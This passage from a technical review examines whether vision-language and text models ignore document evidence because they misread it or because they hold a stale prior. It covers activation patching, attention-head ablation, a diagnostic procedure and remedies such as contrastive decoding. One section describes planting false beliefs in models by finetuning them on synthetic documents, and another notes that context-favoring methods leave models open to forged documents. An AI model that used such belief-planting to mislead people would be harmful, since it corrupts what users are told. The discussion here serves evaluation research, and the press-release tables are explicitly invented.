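| 16–19 | 77% | 37% |
| 20–23 | 28% | 65% |
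| 24–27 | 7% | 86% |

The two columns had to cross somewhere, because the evidence starts at the image's positions and the model produces its answer at the last position. Patching shows the depth of the crossing, which was between 53 and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models, earliest in Llama-3.2-Vision and latest in Fuyu. The exact depth depends on the patch, and it shifted when Vankadaru and DuTell used a different picture of the same scene instead of a gray copy. In text, Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar pattern by converting the activations at each layer into word probabilities. Across the model families they studied, the remembered answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

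Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from an ordinary picture, such as a yellow banana, into a run on a recolored version. Patching every position changed 60 to 84% of answers from the color in the recolored picture to the usual color, compared with 0 to 1% when they patched only the answer position. They concluded that visual information is spread over many positions. But they chose the layers to patch from the point where the image's answer overtakes the remembered one, which in LLaVA-1.5 is on average 42% of the way through the model. According to the table above, little of the evidence has reached the answer position by then, so patching only that position should have almost no effect.

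None of the 900 patched runs changed the model's answer from the usual color to the one in the picture. That isn't surprising, since the patches came from pictures showing the usual color. The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on the activations at the image's positions, but not why the model sometimes answers with the usual color instead of the one in the picture.

For the press release, patching the page's positions in the first layer amounts to giving the model a clean copy. Patching deeper layers is more informative, because if clean activations help in the early layers but not in the later ones, the damage from the poor scan has already spread to other positions by that depth.

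### Removing and amplifying heads

Vankadaru and DuTell next looked for the attention heads that carry the image's evidence into the answer. In each model, they used half of the conflicts to pick the 20 heads that pushed the score furthest towards the image's answer, then tested those heads on the other half. To remove a head, they fixed its output at its average value, so it no longer responded to the particular picture. On seven of eight architectures, this reversed 4 to 25% of the decisions that had followed the image. Removing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. This way of picking heads didn't work on the eighth, Gemma-3, but removing heads chosen by the estimated effect of their removal reversed 7.4%.

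To amplify a head, they tripled the difference between its output and its average. On nine models, this made 12 to 33% of the decisions that had followed the prior follow the image instead. The table shows results for six of those models on the pictures used to choose the heads (the main collection) and on ViLP, which was not used to choose them.

| Model | Image's wins lost by removing heads | Prior's wins recovered by amplifying, main collection | Prior's wins recovered by amplifying, ViLP | Image's wins lost by amplifying, ViLP |
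|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 25% | 33% | 7% | 12% |
| LFM2-VL | 21% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Fuyu | 12% | 18% | 18% | 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| InstructBLIP | 9% | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Idefics2 | 4% | 13% | 14% | 5% |

Amplifying the heads probably recovers so few pictures partly because they carry only part of the image's influence, since most of the image's wins survive their removal. The heads also seem to contribute less when the image loses. In LLaVA-1.5, removing them lowered the margin by about 0.9 on average over all the conflicts, but by only about 0.3 where the prior had won. If the effect were proportional, tripling the heads' response in those cases would have raised the margin by 0.6, but it raised it by only 0.1. Something after the heads, perhaps the response of later layers, must have offset most of the change.

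Amplification also causes errors. On LFM2-VL, it corrected the answers for about 13 ViLP pictures where the model had followed its prior, but lost the correct answers for about 17 where the model had followed the image. On four of the nine models, amplifying the chosen heads corrected no more ViLP answers than amplifying the best set of random heads. If amplifying the copying heads turns "Lind" into "Haddad" and amplifying random heads doesn't, the model had probably registered the new name. If the answer stays "Lind", we can conclude very little from the test.

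Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had similarly modest success with another intervention. They added the average difference between activations for recolored and ordinary pictures to every position, or adjusted selected features of the activations. The largest gain in accuracy was 3.8 percentage points, and the changes generally worked better in early layers than near the point where the image's answer starts to score highest.

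Removing the prior's influence can have a much larger effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* identified a set of heads, 2.5 to 4.8% of the total, that help models say what color an object usually is when the picture shows another color. Removing them changed 68 to 96% of those answers to the color in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers to questions about the picture. The prompt asked for the object's usual color, though, so the same heads may not be responsible when a model answers from memory against the user's wishes.

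### Copying and memory in text models

Early work on text models suggested a clear division between attention heads that copy from the prompt and those that recall facts. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked for the capital. In the later layers of GPT-2 XL, they found *memory heads*, which favored "Paris", and *context heads*, which favored "Rome". They also blocked attention from the answer position to particular words. When the model was answering from memory, hiding "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while hiding "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely, so the subject's name evidently helps trigger the memory.

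Jin and colleagues removed one kind of attention head and raised the share of answers that came from memory from 50% to 94%, averaged across eight models. Removing the other kind raised the share that came from the prompt from 50% to 89%. These effects are large, but the prompts contained a single false sentence, and the models had to already know the right capital.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied longer answers that Llama2-7B wrote from retrieved documents. They scored each attention head by how closely the text it attended to resembled the word the model was producing. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 scored higher in faithful answers than in answers with unsupported or contradictory statements. The heads most closely tied to these errors tended to be *copying heads*, which carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward modules in the later layers also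 changed the word probabilities more when the answer was unfaithful, which suggests that these modules were adding facts from the model's memory.

Part of the result for heads is nearly true by definition, because an answer that departs from a document will resemble it less. Sun and colleagues therefore also disturbed the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward modules. Each change reduced the probability of faithful answers more than the same change to other heads or modules did. Further analysis suggested that copying heads sometimes attended to the wrong text, but that the model more often lost information the heads had already picked up.

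The division between memory heads and context heads has not held up well. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b a prompt containing one false sentence, removed heads one at a time, and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer. When a fluent paragraph replaced that sentence, removing two of those four heads lowered that probability.

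| Head removed | Change in probability of the false answer, one sentence | Change, fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Combining too many useful changes can also reduce their benefit. With the fluent paragraph, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues changed the most effective head or module and to 0.24 when they changed the top three, but only to 0.14 when they changed the top ten. They conclude that one head can carry both memory and context, and that its effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it. Anyone testing the press release should therefore choose heads using prompts of the same length and style, because a "memory head" identified in one-sentence tests may help the model read a full page.

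Some components affect both copying and the spread of answers. *Entropy neurons* are units in a feed-forward module that change how concentrated the output probabilities are but have little effect on the ranking of words. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) fixed 12 of these neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5 at their average values. As a result, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither memory nor the prompt changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons. Only 0.4% of the answers from memory changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

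Entropy neurons therefore seem to suppress copying slightly, but they explain very few answers from memory. In two of the models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, their overall effect was not clearly larger than that of random neurons. They matter here mainly because they can change how much sampled answers vary without changing which answer is most probable. Low spread could then come partly from how the last layer controls confidence, even if the model read the page no better and held the old belief no more firmly. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable word, so they did not measure this effect on spread.

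### Where reading ends and weighing begins

The distinction between noisy perception and a stale prior suggests that a model first extracts evidence from the page and then weighs it. A separate mechanism might then handle conflicts between the evidence and the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell looked for one by repeating their tests on pictures that matched the model's prior. In nine models, the evidence reached the answer position in the same band of layers as in conflicts, or in the next band. Removing the chosen heads lowered the margin by 0.4 to 1.6 in eight models, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 for conflicts.

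They conclude that override happens on the ordinary pathway for reading images. The evidence is good but incomplete. Only 68 to 95 pictures per model matched the model's expectations, and on LLaVA-1.5 just 19 of them changed enough in gray for the patching test. The finding also covers only the route that the image's evidence takes, so separate heads could still supply the remembered answer, as *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found for questions that ask for that answer.

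If override happens in the ordinary pathway, the heads that deliver the evidence also help determine how much it counts. Suppose they pass on only a third of the usual signal for "Haddad". We could describe this as a weak reading of the name or as a low weight on it, and the model's answer would be the same either way. The Gaussian model has separate symbols for the reading and the gain, but a network may not compute them in separate places.

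We can still work out where the evidence was lost. If a probe that passes the blank-page test can decode who took over from the activations on a clean copy but not from those on the original page, the model has probably misread the release. If the probe succeeds on the original page but the release doesn't raise the score for "Haddad" at the answer position, the information was lost between the page and that position. If the score does rise but "Lind" still scores higher, the evidence arrived and the old belief outweighed it.

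Only that final result is a stale prior in the strict sense. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that losing information on the way is common in text. A cleaner scan might help a model with this fault by strengthening the initial signal, and a weaker belief in Lind might help by letting a faint signal override it. The model could therefore respond to both changes even though it had read the page correctly and held a belief of ordinary strength.

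## Reaching a diagnosis: a worked example

Most users can't inspect a model's activations, so they have to diagnose the problem from its answers. In an invented example, a user has a scanned press release that names Haddad as a company's chief executive. The release ends with a list of the group's companies and their chief executives, and the row below Haddad's names Berg, who runs a sister company. The user asks a model who runs Haddad's company, 40 times without the release and 40 times with it. Without it, the model answers "Lind" 38 times and "Moreau" twice, an entropy of 0.20 nats. With the release in its prompt, the model might produce any of these four results.

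| | Old name | Scattered | Split | Wrong row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lind" | 37 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| "Haddad" | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Other names | 1 | 18 (six names, three times each) | 0 | 40 (all "Berg") |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 1.85 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Errors that repeat "Lind" | 37 of 38 | 8 of 26 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

Entropy alone does not distinguish the old-name result from the wrong-row result, because it is low in both and close to its closed-book value. Small samples bias entropy downward, but too slightly to matter here. The difference is in the errors, since almost all of those in the old-name result repeat the closed-book answer and none in the wrong-row result do.

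Forty samples are enough for this comparison. The 95% interval for the share of errors that repeat "Lind" is about 87 to 99% in the old-name result and 17 to 50% in the scattered one. The samples are barely enough, though, to show that the release had any effect in the old-name result. The two "Haddad" answers suggest that it did, since the name never came up closed-book. But a name that the model gives 5% of the time closed-book would still be missing from 40 samples about 13% of the time.

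The eight "Lind" errors in the scattered result weren't necessarily caused by a firm prior, because a model also falls back on memory when it can't make out a name.

### Testing each result further

The next step is to run four tests, each of which changes the page or the model and collects another 40 answers. The first uses ten new versions of the page, with four answers to each, that keep the wording and scan quality but change the typeface and row order. The second uses a clean copy. The third replaces all the names with invented ones on a scan as poor as the original. The fourth gives the original page to a second model. That model also answers "Lind" closed-book, so if it answers "Haddad" when given the page, the name almost certainly came from the page. The results below are invented too.

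| Test | Old name | Scattered | Split | Wrong row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new versions | "Lind" on all ten | Wrong names that change with the version | Both names on nine of the ten | Whoever is in the next row |
| Clean copy | 3 right | 37 right | 38 right | 0 right |
| Invented names | 37 right | 13 right | 38 right | 0 right |
| Second model | 34 right | 29 right | 35 right | 40 right |
| Diagnosis | Stale prior | Scattered misreading | Undetermined | Repeated misreading |

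The new versions don't identify the cause of the old-name result, because the model would answer "Lind" every time whether it had a firm prior or the page was nearly illegible. The second model's results show that the page is legible, though perhaps only to a better reader. The results with invented names show that the first model can read it too, and the clean copy barely helps, so the prior is the likely cause.

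In the wrong-row result, reordering the rows changes the answer to whoever is now below Haddad. A remembered fact about Berg couldn't produce that pattern. The clean copy doesn't help because the model can already read the names but picks the wrong one.

In the split result, one version out of ten was unanimous. That is about what chance predicts, because a model equally likely to give either name would give the same name all four times on one version in eight. If all ten had been unanimous, five for each name, the model would probably have been reading some versions and relying on memory for the rest. Here it gives both names on nearly every version, and either providing a clean copy or removing the prior is enough to make it answer Haddad. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) labels each failure by the fault whose correction alone would make the answer right. Under that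 rule, this failure would get two labels. Running the same tests on other companies could show whether the scan or the belief is the unusual one.

Rewording the question is a less useful test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calculates the share of rewordings that produce a correct answer, which separates errors that some wordings fix from errors that persist under all of them. That share could be near zero for both the old name and the wrong row, so it might not distinguish them.

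A second model is most informative when it disagrees with the first. If both models answered "Berg", they might share a weakness in reading tables. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

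### A decision table

The same reasoning gives a general rule for failures in which the evidence is true and relevant.

| Pattern | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Most errors repeat the closed-book answer, invented names help, and a clean copy doesn't | Stale prior |
| Most errors repeat the closed-book answer, a clean copy helps, and invented names don't | Page too unclear to read |
| Errors give several new answers, which change with the version of the page | Scattered misreading |
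| Errors follow one pattern, which recurs with invented names | Repeated misreading |
| A clean copy and invented names each help, or neither does and no pattern recurs | Undetermined |
| Closed-book answers vary widely, or there are fewer than ten errors | Undetermined |

The repeated-misreading row also covers a model that confuses the successor with the predecessor. It answers "Lind" on the real page, as a model with a stale prior would, but on the invented page it names the invented predecessor. Instructing the model to answer only from the document is an easy extra check.

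"Most" and "help" need cutoffs, such as four errors in five or a rise of ten correct answers in 40. Anyone using the table should set these cutoffs before looking at the answers, to avoid adjusting them to fit the expected diagnosis. The best way to choose them is to run the procedure on failures whose cause is already known.

### Planting the causes

Test cases can be built so that the cause of the error is known in advance. To create a misreading, one can damage a page that the model reads correctly until it no longer does. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, did this with pictures of people, places, logos, paintings and species. They combined blur, random noise, compression and lower resolution at four levels of severity, and kept the first version on which a model stopped recognizing the subject. For a diagnosis of ignored evidence, the test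 set should also include more heavily damaged pages, because these are most likely to produce a firm-looking "Lind".

One way to plant a stale prior is to train the belief into the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a language model writes documents that support a claim and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per claim in each of 25 models. It also tried a cheaper method, training a model to treat facts listed in its prompt as true, but the model gave up the resulting beliefs more easily when a user argued back. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on documents changed what models believed even when the documents were openly labeled as synthetic and false.

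For the press release, the trainer would invent a company and write several thousand articles naming Lind as its head. The trainer would use closed-book questions to confirm that the model had learned this belief, then give it a clear release naming Haddad. A planted belief may still differ from one that builds up during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* found that such training biases a model's activations towards the planted subject. Mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how strongly the model held the belief.

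*DO-Bench* varies both causes in one design. It presents each of its 124 scenes with four levels of prior, set by wording such as "I suspect" or "I am certain" that an object is absent. It also shows the object in two closer views. Because the priors are statements in the prompt, a model that goes along with them may just be deferring to the user.

Once the causes are planted, someone who doesn't know which cause produced each failure applies the decision table. Suppose there are 100 failures of each kind, with these invented results.

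| Planted cause | Diagnosed as stale prior | Diagnosed as misreading | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in belief, clear page | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Damaged page, ordinary belief | 10 | 75 | 15 |

Excluding undetermined cases, the diagnosis is wrong for 5 of 85 stale priors (6%) and 10 of 85 misreadings (12%). Its reliability in practice also depends on how common each cause is. If 90% of real failures are misreadings, then out of 1,000 failures, the procedure will correctly identify 80 stale priors and misdiagnose 90 misreadings as stale priors. A diagnosis of "stale prior" would then be right only 47% of the time. If the two causes were equally common, it would be right 89% of the time.

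The planted set should include failures with both causes, for which "undetermined" is often the right verdict. It should also include several kinds of misreading, because if they all came from blur, a clean copy would always correct them and the procedure would look better than it is. Half the cases can be used to choose the cutoffs and the other half to score them.

### Has anyone tested changes in spread this way?

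No study seems to have planted both misreadings and stale priors and then checked whether changes in spread distinguish the two. The predictions about spread therefore rest on theory and on experiments that tested parts of it.

In the closest study, Vo and colleagues tried to distinguish pictures they had degraded from clear pictures of subjects the model didn't recognize. They tested several standard measures of answer uncertainty, including semantic entropy. The best scored 34.0, compared with 31.4 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect method. A probe of the model's activations at the end of the image scored 97.0. On the three other distinctions they tested, the best uncertainty measure was also within about three points of guessing.

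Spread did poorly here when measured once, on one version of the input. The result is weaker evidence about changes in spread, which the team did not measure, and neither group of pictures involved a stale prior. The probe's score may also be inflated, because only one of the two groups was degraded and the probe could have succeeded partly by detecting blur.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed known amounts of context from questions and found that the entropy of repeated answers rose steadily as accuracy fell. Entropy was about 80% lower with the full context than with none. This supports using the spread of answers to detect missing evidence, but the study did not plant an outdated belief that could have kept entropy low.

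A diagnostic score needs testing on planted cases. In *Auditing Contextual Knowledge in Multimodal Inference* (2026), deliberately giving a prediction system wrong background information increased its errors. A score designed to flag conflicts caught only about 11% of those cases at the chosen threshold.

### Repairing misreadings

Voting works well when misreadings are scattered. In the scattered result, only 35% of the answers are right, but the wrong ones are divided among seven names, so "Haddad" wins the vote. Its lead over "Lind" could be due to chance, since "Haddad" would get at least 14 of their 22 combined answers 14% of the time if the two names were equally likely. Voting would not improve the other results. It would return "Lind" for the old name and "Berg" for the wrong row, and chance would decide the split.

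Real questions contain a mixture of such cases. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting on 198 hard science problems raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 34.2 to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 57% of the individual problems. Large gains on a few problems outweighed these losses. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when voters share a cause of error, adding more voters can't fix the cases where that cause makes each voter less than 50% likely to be right. This limit can be avoided when the wrong votes are scattered across different answers, because the right answer then needs only more votes than any one rival. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat an unweighted vote.

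Having the model read each document separately can work better than sampling more answers from one reading. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave a model each retrieved document on its own and combined the predictions, giving more weight to those with lower entropy. Compared with putting all the documents in one prompt, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The weighting assumes that a confident prediction comes from a useful document. A model with a firm prior could be just as confident after reading an irrelevant document, and the method would then give extra weight to "Lind".

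Repeated misreadings need different input or a different model. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three times on each of 172 questions about short videos. A vote among the three runs scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of a single call, because the same misreading often appeared in at least two runs. Sending only the 31 questions on which the runs disagreed to Claude Opus 4.8, which received still frames, raised the score to 82.0%. These differences come from only a handful of questions, but on a set of 1,001 the same method gained 1.4 points over the best of three single runs. The method can't fix the wrong-row result, because all 40 answers there agree and the question would never reach the second model.

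Clearer input can have a very large effect if it supplies exactly what the model missed. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) tested Gemini-3.8-flash on 201 questions about sounds, such as how fast a passing car was going. The model got 29.3% right from the recording alone and 31.3% when the prompt also stated the rule it needed, such as how pitch changes with speed. When the prompt described the relevant sounds in words as well, it got 98.5% right. Wei and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove perception was the only fault, partly because some descriptions may have made the answer easy to recognize. For the press release, the equivalent is typing out Haddad's row. That could also help a model with a stale prior, since a plain sentence is often stronger evidence than an image.

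More input isn't necessarily clearer. When Saluru doubled the number of video frames that Claude received, the score fell from 82.0 to 78.4%.

Vo and colleagues used probes to predict why a model would fail, then had GPT-5 apply a matching fix by repairing the image, naming the subject, rewording the question or supplying facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings the supplied facts accounted for the largest part of the gain, so the gain reflects GPT-5's knowledge as well as the quality of the diagnosis.

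### Repairing stale priors

*Contrastive decoding* reduces the influence of memory while the model writes. The software computes the next-token probabilities with and without the document, then favors tokens that the document made more likely:

score(y) = (1 + β) log p(y | document, question) − β log p(y | question),

where β sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose that each name is one token and that, in the old-name result, the model gives "Haddad" a probability of 5% with the release and 0.5% without it, while "Lind" goes from 95% without it to 92.5% with it. "Moreau" has the rest. With β = 1 the probability of "Haddad" rises to 35%, and with β = 2 it rises to 85%.

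The formula boosts whatever the document made more likely, including a misreading, so "Berg" would stay at 100% in the wrong-row result. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the contrast promotes the wrong answer "Columbia" because its probability without the documents was so low. Their results also suggest that the benefit depends on the model. Adding a form of contrast to their method raised the average gain for Llama-2-7B from 2.5 to 11.7 points but made almost no difference for Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. They suspect that memory interferes less in those two models.

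*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on six models. Some passages had altered or counterfactual answers that contradicted what the models had learned, and the others were ordinary.

| Method | Score on altered passages | Score on ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Vote among three plain answers | 60.4 | 74.9 | 3.00 |
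| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Contrastive decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Voting tripled the compute and barely helped with the conflicts, as expected if most samples repeat the same memorized answer. Contrastive decoding gained 7.8 points on the altered passages but lost 2.1 on the ordinary ones, where it damaged answers that were already right. Accept-or-Repair, the paper's method, avoids that loss by keeping any short answer whose text appears in the passage. It uses contrastive decoding only on the other answers, and rejects a repair that repeats the closed-book answer when the passage supports a different one.

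The check works well when the old answer is missing from the document. On the passages with substituted names, it identified 99.5% of the answers that models had repeated from the original version. But the press release reads "Haddad succeeds Lind", so "Lind" would pass the check and the method would miss the error. "Berg" would pass too.

Another option is to repair every answer that matches the model's closed-book answer. Lee and colleagues found that this gained only 1.5 points on passages with substituted names and lost 0.8 on ordinary passages, where memory and passage usually agree. Repairing answers that were missing from the passage gained 5.9 points on the substituted passages and 1.3 on the ordinary ones. A match with the closed-book answer is useful for diagnosis only when the passage contradicts that answer.

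All these remedies rely on the document being right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that contrastive decoding and other methods that favor the context fail badly when the context is wrong. A developer who applied them to every query to fix one stale belief would make the model easier to mislead with a forged release.

Further training is the main alternative. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes training models to follow the context more faithfully, but this carries a similar risk. The developer could instead train the model on recent articles about Haddad. The experiments with planted beliefs suggest that this could change the model's belief, although they used false claims and so don't measure how well training would correct an outdated belief. If it worked, it would remove the conflict about this company and should leave the model about as cautious towards other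 documents as before.
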